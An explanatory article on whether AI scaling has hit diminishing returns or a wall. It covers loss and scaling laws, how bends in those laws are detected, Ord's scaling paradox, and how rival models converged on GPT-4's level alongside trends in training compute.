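# Diminishing returns, plateaus and claims that AI scaling has hit a wall

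## What is being scaled, and what a plateau could mean

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving models by making them larger and using more computing power and training data. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude owe much of their progress to it. Since 2022, critics and sometimes people inside the industry have argued that scaling is reaching its limits, usually using the terms "diminishing returns", "plateau" or "wall". These terms cover several different claims, and evidence for one may not be relevant to another. Distinguishing between them requires some knowledge of how developers build models and what they measure during development.

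### How developers build a model

Training starts with text, which software cuts into tokens (short words or pieces of words). The model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. It is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. This first and usually largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces the base model.

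In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes the same stage as training a compressor. The two descriptions are equivalent because text that a program can predict well takes little space to store. In his view, most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that this one simple process produces.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two orders of magnitude more compute is a hundred times as much.

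Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, notes that this total includes post-training, though a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". If the GPT-4 estimate is about right, many far more capable models took less than five times its compute. Much of the improvement comes from algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given result, so compute alone doesn't measure progress.

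A base model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with three more questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model after pre-training. It includes further training on examples of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. Training that rewards correct final answers to hard problems produces a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first reasoning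 model that most people heard of.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model. Developers can scale it too, by letting the model write for longer or make several attempts, though this costs more money each time someone uses the model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes between using inference compute to answer customers' requests and using it inside the lab as part of a more complex training program. Reinforcement learning uses it for training, since the model has to write out its attempts before they can be scored. Several developers had adopted inference scaling by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

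There are at least three places to add compute (pretraining, post-training and inference), so the word "scaling" is ambiguous on its own. Before 2024 it nearly always meant pretraining.

### Loss and scaling laws

Developers judge a base model by its loss, the model's average surprise at the true next token on text it did not see in training. A lower loss is better. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model, given "I really like", assigns "chocolate" a probability of 5%. The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, or 3.0. It would be 0.7 at 50% and zero at 100%. If the model also gave "really" a 2% chance after "I" (a surprise of 3.9) and "like" a 20% chance after "I really" (1.6), its loss on the sentence would be the average of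 the three, 2.8. A real measurement averages over a great many tokens.

"Cross-entropy" and "log-perplexity" are other names for this quantity. It never reaches zero on ordinary text, because nobody who has read only "I really like" can be sure that "chocolate" comes next. The part that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss. The loss also depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so one company's loss is not comparable with another's.

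A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to compute, model size or data. Researchers train a series of small models of increasing size, plot their losses, and extend the curve to sizes that nobody has trained yet. Each tenfold increase in compute typically removes a similar share of the loss that can still be removed, so each step lowers loss by less than the last and takes ten times as much compute. Returns therefore diminish even when a scaling law holds perfectly.

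A bend is a lasting change in the slope of the scaling law, so that more compute yields less improvement than the earlier fit predicted. A wall is a point beyond which more of an input brings no useful gain. A plateau is a period in which some measured quantity hardly changes, whether because of a wall or for another reason, such as a delayed data center.

### Five claims in one phrase

Someone who declares that scaling has hit a wall may mean any of these:

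- (a) The input claim: developers have stopped increasing the inputs.
- (b) The loss claim: loss has stopped falling as compute grows.
- (c) The capability claim: capability has stopped rising as loss falls.
- (d) The perception claim: users have stopped noticing gains in capability.
- (e) The cost claim: gains continue but no longer repay what they cost.

If the input claim is true, nobody has tried the method at a larger size, so it has not failed. Taken broadly, the claim is currently false. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. It puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But these figures cover all of a company's computing, so they can grow fast while the pretraining run behind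 its flagship model stays the same size. Some observers think this happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before early 2026.

That matters a good deal for the loss claim, the only one of the five that would contradict a scaling law. Testing it takes a chart of loss against compute, but OpenAI's published chart shows loss against date, and Raschka would still like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together on the chart by date, although almost three years separate them. If gw is right about the missing scale-up, this apparent wall is mostly evidence for the input claim. Whatever caused the flat stretch,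 it was a plateau that has since ended. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

The capability claim concerns the link between loss and what a finished model can do. That link could be weak because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with anything difficult. A model could get better at predicting commas and boilerplate without getting better at proofs. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A clean test would put two base models with different losses through identical post-training. Nobody outside the companies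 has such a comparison, but figures that Faisal reports from Kaplan's post offer a rough substitute. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (about 0.876 against roughly 0.90) and a higher score on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI (137 against 127). This is only one pair of models, and their post-training surely differed.

Whether users notice progress is a separate question, because it depends on what they ask for. Someone who only wants recipes could get good ones in 2023 and cannot tell that models have since learned to debug a compiler. Users can also notice progress late and all at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as only incrementally better than their predecessors, yet good enough to cross "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems opened up.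 If he is right, the perception claim could have been true of many programmers one month and false the next, without any change in the pace of underlying progress.

The cost claim has two versions that people often treat as one. The first is about whether customers will pay enough for the better model to cover its training and running costs. The second is about whether the same money would buy a larger gain elsewhere. A larger pretraining run might lower the loss exactly as predicted and still be a poor purchase in a year when reinforcement learning gives more for each dollar. In that case the cost claim is true of one stage of training, and it makes the input claim true as well, because a company that reasons this way will keep its pretraining runs the same size. Outsiders then see the loss stay flat over time and start to talk about a wall.

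### One release, five verdicts

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron 2 a year after Heron 1. Both use the same base model, so pretraining compute has not grown and the pretraining loss is identical, but the company spent the year on reinforcement learning. Heron 2 writes out long reasoning and solves 70% of a set of hard mathematics problems, where Heron 1 solved 30%. Each answer costs eight times as much to produce, and the subscription still costs $20 a month. Most subscribers want help tidying their emails, and they mainly notice that the new model is slower.

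Whether Heron has hit a wall depends on which claim is meant. The input claim is true of pretraining compute but not of the company's total compute, which rose. The flat loss doesn't support the loss claim, because nobody added compute to the pretraining run. The release doesn't test the capability claim either, because that claim is about what happens when loss falls, and here loss stayed flat while capability more than doubled on one test. The perception claim is true for people who use Heron for emails but not for mathematicians. The cost claim is true at today's prices, and will stay true as long as answers remain expensive and mathematicians pay no more than other users.

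Suppose instead that the company did train a new base model for Heron 2, with ten times the compute, and the loss came out the same. If the run had no bugs and enough good data, that would be serious evidence for the loss claim. The mathematics score might still be 70%, because reinforcement learning would have raised it in either case. A subscriber could not tell the two cases apart by using the model or reading its benchmark scores.

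OpenAI's real models followed something close to the first version. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the internal index that Faisal describes. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, the data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's public version of the index, o3 scored 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 in August and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December, all while OpenAI's loss barely moved.

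The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, drew the distinction early in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, a response to a remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The piece compared the situation to a car industry in which combustion engines improve more slowly just as the first hybrids and electric cars arrive. The analogy is fair up to a point, but it assumes that the new engines will keep improving. Reinforcement learning and inference compute can run into diminishing returns too, and all five claims apply to them as much as to pretraining.

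### The claim since 2022

People have repeatedly claimed that AI scaling has hit a wall. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, made the claim in a 2022 article, a year before GPT-4. It returned in 2024, when rivals had caught up with GPT-4 but no model had clearly surpassed it. It returned again that autumn, with reports of disappointing training runs and remarks by Marc Andreessen and Satya Nadella that Marcus collected in Fortune (2025). The releases of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August revived it. The New Yorker published *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that August, and the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* asked whether AI had plateaued. The latest round began in November 2026, when OpenAI published its loss curve.

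## Diminishing returns on a power law, and how a wall would differ

The usual scaling law for loss is a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

The power law is L(C) = E + A·C^(−a), where C is training compute and L(C) is the loss of the resulting model. E is the irreducible loss, and A·C^(−a) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The coefficient A sets the size of the reducible loss and depends on the text, the tokens and the units of compute. The exponent a sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−a), whether the original run was small or large.

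This formula implies diminishing returns. If a is 0.15, increasing compute tenfold means that each extra unit removes only about a fourteenth as much loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which states the formula in this form, treats it as a local empirical model because different training regimes can have different slopes. The fitted values of E, A and a apply only to the training regime they were fitted to.

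### Two historical fits

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known early fit in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found an exponent of about 0.05, with no E in the formula. With that exponent, doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

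A curve with no floor can't continue forever, because it heads for zero. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as much data. Eventually there would be too little data to reach the predicted loss, and two of their formulas would contradict each other. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, with a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when surprise is measured with the natural logarithm.) If the outside estimate for GPT-4 is right, its training used about twenty times that much compute.

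The contradiction turned out to be a problem with the recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. Their formula separates the two inputs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

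N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is E, interpreted as the entropy of natural text. If a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, both fractions shrink at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the combined exponent as the product of the two exponents divided by their sum. This is (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute leaves about 70% of the reducible loss. With these constants, an optimal run of a little over 10²³ FLOP has 0.30 nats of reducible loss. Multiplying the compute by 10, 100 and 1,000 reduces this to 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10 nats, and the total loss falls from 1.99 to 1.90, 1.84 and 1.79.

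Exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 are compatible because the first describes how the whole loss shrinks and the second describes only the reducible part. Around 10²⁰ FLOP, the size of the larger runs in the 2020 study, the Hoffmann formula predicts that the total loss falls by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, which is almost what Kaplan's team found. Around 10²⁵ FLOP, the same formula predicts a fall of only 2.5%. The improvement is smaller because the irreducible part makes up 92% of the total loss instead of 65%, not because the curve has bent.

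Extending the 2020 curve that far would therefore have predicted much too low a loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) measured this kind of error on public models. A power law without a floor underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats. Adding a floor cut the average prediction error on one word-prediction test from about 22% to 6%.

### The same curve on different axes

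On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 10 is as far from 1 as 100 is from 10. Subtracting E from the loss and taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives:

log(L − E) = log A − a·log C

This is a straight line with slope −a. The line falls by the same distance with every tenfold step to the right, because each step removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss.

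The same numbers look like a stall when plotted against compute on a linear axis. If the axis runs from zero to the largest budget, the first three of the four Hoffmann points sit in the left tenth of the chart, along with more than three quarters of the total drop in loss. The curve then falls by only 0.05 nats across the remaining nine tenths. A reader who sees only this chart could easily conclude that scaling worked until recently and then stopped, although each step removed 30% of the remaining reducible loss.

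A third way to draw the chart is to use logarithmic axes without subtracting E. The line then starts out fairly straight and gradually flattens, which looks a lot like a bend. Avoiding this requires a good estimate of E, which is hard to get from small models because their losses are far above it.

### Four shapes

The table shows the loss under four curves as compute grows from the same starting point. The first row uses the 2020 exponent and the second uses the 2022 constants. The last two rows match the second row until compute has grown a hundredfold, then depart from it by invented amounts.

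| Shape | Start | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | ×10,000 | Reducible loss left after the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken power law, no floor | 1.99 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 89% |
| Approach to an irreducible loss of 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.79 | 1.76 | 70% |
| Bend at ×100 | 1.99 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.81 | 90% |
| Wall at ×100 | 1.99 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 100% |

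Only the first row is easy to tell from the others. At a thousand times the starting compute, the bend's loss is 0.03 nats above the healthy curve's and 0.02 nats below the wall's. The last column separates the shapes much more clearly than the raw losses do, but calculating it requires knowing E.

A model whose loss is close to the irreducible loss has learned nearly all it can from predicting that text, and a better method won't lower the loss much further. A model stuck at 1.84 is still 0.15 nats above that limit. A bend or wall of that kind may come from poor data, a bug or a bad recipe, and a different recipe may remove it, as the switch to more data did in 2022.

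### Why a bend can stay hidden

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With a single break, and with letters matched to the earlier formula, it is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a) · [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−b·f)

The break occurs at compute d, where the exponent changes by b. A smaller f makes the break sharper. Far below d, C/d is tiny and the bracket is almost exactly 1, so only the plain power law remains. Far above d, the bracket behaves like (C/d)^(−b), so the exponent becomes a + b. Returns get worse if b is negative and improve if it is positive. Each additional break adds another bracket.

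The formula shows why small runs may give no warning. Suppose the break is sharp, with f = 0.2, and the exponent drops from 0.15 to 0.05, much like the bend in the table. At a tenth of the break's compute, the bracket changes the reducible loss by less than one part in a million, which is too little to measure. At the break, the reducible loss is 1.4% above the old curve, or about 0.002 nats. A developer would have to train at ten times the break's compute to see even the 0.03-nat difference in the table.

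Caballero's team ran into this problem with real models. They trained Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples. The formula could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging over infinitely many runs, they still needed data up to 415 examples. They concluded that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a break that is sharp enough and far enough beyond the fitted runs.

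This break was an improvement, so small runs can hide a steeper curve as well as a flatter one. In the team's comparisons, their formula gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of vision tasks and 75% of language tasks. But with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so fitting a break to a disappointing result after the fact proves little.

The opposite error is to see a bend that comes only from a bad fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the Hoffmann data from the position and color of each point in a published chart. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the constants less accurate. Their corrected fit has E = 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, which combine to about 0.18. The curve from the published constants and the corrected curve both give a loss of 2.14 at 10²² FLOP, but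 at 10²⁶ FLOP the first gives 1.80 and the second 1.88. A company that expected 1.80 and measured 1.88 might well have decided that scaling was failing, even though its model was on the corrected curve.

Careful fitting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other curves that matched four sets of real training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of the difference came from imperfect fitting, but Mlodozeniec and Frei also built an artificial example in which two nearly optimal fits differed by a factor of 75.

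The choice of formula matters too. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Hoffmann formula with a modified law in which parameters and data interact. The two predicted the most distant runs about equally well when fitted to a full grid of runs, but when they were fitted to an L-shaped subset of the grid, the Hoffmann formula's error was about six times as large. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends holding back some of the larger pilot runs as a test and checking whether the prediction errors drift in one direction. A drift can reveal a changing slope or floor before a developer commits to a big run. This is a sensible check, but it can't detect a sharp break beyond the last pilot run.

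### Curves that held and curves that bent

The best public test of a long extrapolation comes from Marin, an open model-building project. The team fitted a scaling law to the small models in its Delphi suite, which all share one recipe, and registered a forecast before training the largest. According to the Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss of a run with 10²³ FLOP, 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The team based the forecast on runs about 300 times smaller, and because it registered the forecast first, it could not have chosen the fit afterwards. This is strong evidence that a well-controlled curve can hold over more than two orders of magnitude.

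The same runs also show that the size of a forecast's error depends heavily on how the forecast is made. *Meta Models* (2026) examined seven larger Delphi runs, including the largest. The Marin team's forecast missed their losses by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Hoffmann-style fit to the smaller runs missed by 0.149. The second error is about five times the gap between a healthy curve and a bend in the table above, even though the curve did not break.

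Other researchers do find that the slope changes. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits its loss curves with two power-law terms plus a floor, citing earlier work in which one term was not enough. The steeper term matters most at first and then fades, leaving the shallower one, so returns worsen gradually. This is technically a bend, but it is mild, and a developer can anticipate it if the early runs are good enough to separate the two terms.

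All of this evidence comes from well below the frontier. The largest Delphi run used about a two-hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and at larger sizes outsiders have mostly had to rely on benchmark scores and whatever the companies publish. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog analysis of GPT-4.5, plotted benchmark scores against compute for Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and drew a trend through them. GPT-4.5, with an estimated ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, landed on or above that trend.

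That is encouraging but weak evidence, because benchmark scores also reflect post-training and the compute figure is an estimate. A poor result at this scale would have been ambiguous too. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) cautions from practical experience that a bigger model with more compute does not get better quite as automatically as people now assume.

### Ord's scaling paradox

A scaling curve may be discouraging even if it never breaks. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws showed poor returns from the start. The 2020 paper had noted that its power laws imply diminishing returns, but the industry mostly took them as a reason to scale up.

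Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow that steeply, and they usually deal with powers of 3 or lower. He adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, people who spent 70 times as much would expect a visible improvement and would not treat it as a triumph. He thinks better algorithms don't fix this, because they lower the constant in front of the power law but don't change the exponent. He calls the result "poor but predictable scaling", and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours he described the long-standing trend as "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

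The arithmetic is right for the 2020 fit, but the 20th power depends on leaving out the floor of irreducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute under the Hoffmann exponent, and about fifty times under the corrected one. A 70-fold increase in compute, like those between GPT generations, would then remove roughly half of the remaining reducible loss. The compute required still grows steeply, but as about the sixth power of the improvement rather than the 20th.

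Ord also notes that the Hoffmann paper's loss curve isn't quite straight on logarithmic axes, and infers that returns are even worse than a power law. That inference is doubtful, because a power law with a floor, E, flattens in the same way unless E is subtracted before plotting.

A stronger reply is that loss is the wrong measure of what the compute achieves. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text. This would raise the loss by a constant that no model can remove, so improvements would look smaller as a percentage even though the models were equally good. The useful measure is how far the loss is above the lowest value any model could reach, and they suggested that even a small decrease in that distance could mean a significant gain in quality.

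The Hoffmann study shows that a difference of a few hundredths of a nat can matter. Its model Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. By the study's fitted formula, their losses differed by only 0.05 to 0.06 nats, less than 3% of the total loss. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. On the compute-optimal curve, an equal reduction in loss would have required nearly four times the compute. One pair of models on one exam can't establish how loss relates to ability in general.

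Ord accepts much of this. He writes that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures, and that if financial returns rise steeply enough with quality, a company could rationally keep spending despite the exponent. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's response on LessWrong, suggests that poor returns on inference compute would matter less if there were thresholds, so that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Its author was unsure whether such thresholds exist. AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which makes thresholds harder to dismiss, although a solved problem does not by itself show how the chance of success grew with spending.

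## Convergence at GPT-4's level and the long gap between larger training runs

Between early 2023 and the middle of 2024, OpenAI's rivals caught up with GPT-4, and for more than a year nobody went far beyond it. These were two separate developments, though commentators often treated them as one. Convergence can happen while the leader is improving quickly, as long as the followers improve faster. Only a plateau at the frontier, where the leader stops improving, could be evidence that scaling has stopped working.

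### Scores from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows both the convergence and the long gap. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a score of 126.2. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024 with 126.5, a gain of 0.3 points in almost a year. GPT-4 Turbo then reached 127.6 in April, GPT-4o 128.8 in May and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June. The best score had risen by less than 4 points in 15 months, with nearly all of the gain in the last four months.

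The companies trailing OpenAI improved much faster. Meta's best model went from 113.6 in July 2023 (Llama 2-70B) to 129.0 a year later (Llama 3.1-405B), so someone who followed only Meta's releases would have thought that progress was very fast. Anthropic started from Claude 2 and gained more than 10 points over almost the same period. In July 2023, GPT-4 led Claude 2 by nearly 7 points and Llama 2 by more than 12. By July 2024, the best models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Google were within 3 points of each other.

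The convergence is clear in these data, but the plateau is less certain. GPT-4's 90% confidence interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which includes every later score up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The true frontier may not have risen at all, or it may have risen by 8 or 9 points. Epoch AI also lists an updated GPT-4 from June 2023 at 121.9, more than 4 points below the March original. That gap is larger than the frontier's measured rise over the 15 months. Uncertainty in the scores can't explain Meta's gain, because the confidence intervals for its two models are far apart.

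The scores also shift when the index changes. Epoch AI gives no interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 or GPT-5 at exactly 150, probably because these two models fix the scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI table and 153.1 in the later one. o3 leads GPT-4o by 22 points on the scores that Lorica quotes and by 18 on Epoch AI's. A one-point lead, like most of those in 2024, therefore means very little. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group moved the index to a Bayesian statistical model to get better-justified uncertainty estimates.

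### Why rivals caught up and the leader slowed

One explanation is that everyone was training at about the same scale. The table combines the index scores with training-compute estimates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Index score (90% interval) | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the compute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time |
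| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 (none given) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data |
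| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 (122.6–129.2) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Several clues combined |

The compute estimates differ by a factor of less than 2.5, but this agreement is partly circular, as the last column shows. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores, so models with similar scores were bound to get similar estimates. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Only one pair of estimates, for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, supports the explanation without depending on scores, and those two are within a factor of two of each other.

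Two models in the same accuracy test show that catching up with GPT-4 didn't require similar compute. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from May 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and has an index score of 124.6. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a third of GPT-4's, and has a score of 129.1. By 2024, other developers knew how to get GPT-4's results with much less compute.

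Such know-how costs much more to discover than to copy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments and other research. A competitor who learns which recipe worked can skip most of the failed experiments. Some recipes are public, like DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to balance parameters and data, and employees take others with them when they change companies.

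Companies that train on much the same public web pages can also expect models with much the same knowledge, and after 2023 the web contained a lot of text written by GPT-4. But shared data and borrowed know-how explain only why followers approach the leader. Data could have stopped the leader as well only if good text was running out.

Developers may also have been aiming for lower prices rather than higher scores. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, a newsletter article from November 2024, noted that Google and Anthropic had updated their small and medium-sized models but not their largest ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini scored 126.9 in July 2024, slightly above the original GPT-4. An index that ignores price does not show progress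 when a small model matches a large model from the previous year.

The last explanation is a real ceiling, which the newsletter Understanding AI had raised in December 2023, when Google's own benchmarks showed its largest model, Gemini Ultra, only slightly ahead of GPT-4. The newsletter reasoned that Google was the company most likely to outdo OpenAI, so either Google had made mistakes or the standard design of language models was reaching diminishing returns. It guessed the second, and eleven months later it said the guess had held up well.

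This was a reasonable inference, but it depended on Google having made a much larger attempt. Epoch AI estimates Gemini Ultra's training compute at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times GPT-4's. With the Hoffmann exponent, an increase of that size removes only about an eighth of the reducible loss, so an incremental improvement was roughly in line with the scaling law. Later scores also rule out a ceiling at GPT-4's level, even for models without reasoning training, though returns above that level may still have been poor. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 134.3 in October 2024, and GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025.

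### The missing hundredfold step

OpenAI had increased training compute roughly a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, though Ord puts the same increase at 70 times. At a hundredfold, GPT-5 would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, rounds this to 10²⁷ and compares it to repeating GPT-2's training run a million times.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, went only part of the way, and it is unclear how far. Epoch AI's table of large models lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, while other estimates put it at ten times. The lower figure is also inferred from benchmark scores. That method assumes that a model turned its compute into ability about as efficiently as its peers did, so it underestimates the compute of a model that used a lot to little effect. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, which suggests it was such a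 model, so the higher figure seems more likely.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was very likely the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI has not confirmed this estimate, which covers the final training run, including post-training. The company's total research compute probably grew, since projections had that spending rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

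Epoch AI's explanation is that extra compute had become more useful in post-training than in pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then reasoning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

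OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the experiments would have taken too long, because each attempt at a task takes more compute on a larger model and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, since post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total.

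Elon Musk's company xAI did scale up. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch AI warns that this figure relies on xAI's often vague public statements. Grok 4 scores 146.9 on the capabilities index, about the same as OpenAI's o3, which probably used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

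### What a run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires

A short calculation gives the number of chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, each chip then contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations:

10²⁷ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 320,000 chips

With 200,000 chips the same run would take nearly five months, and with 100,000 it would take more than nine.

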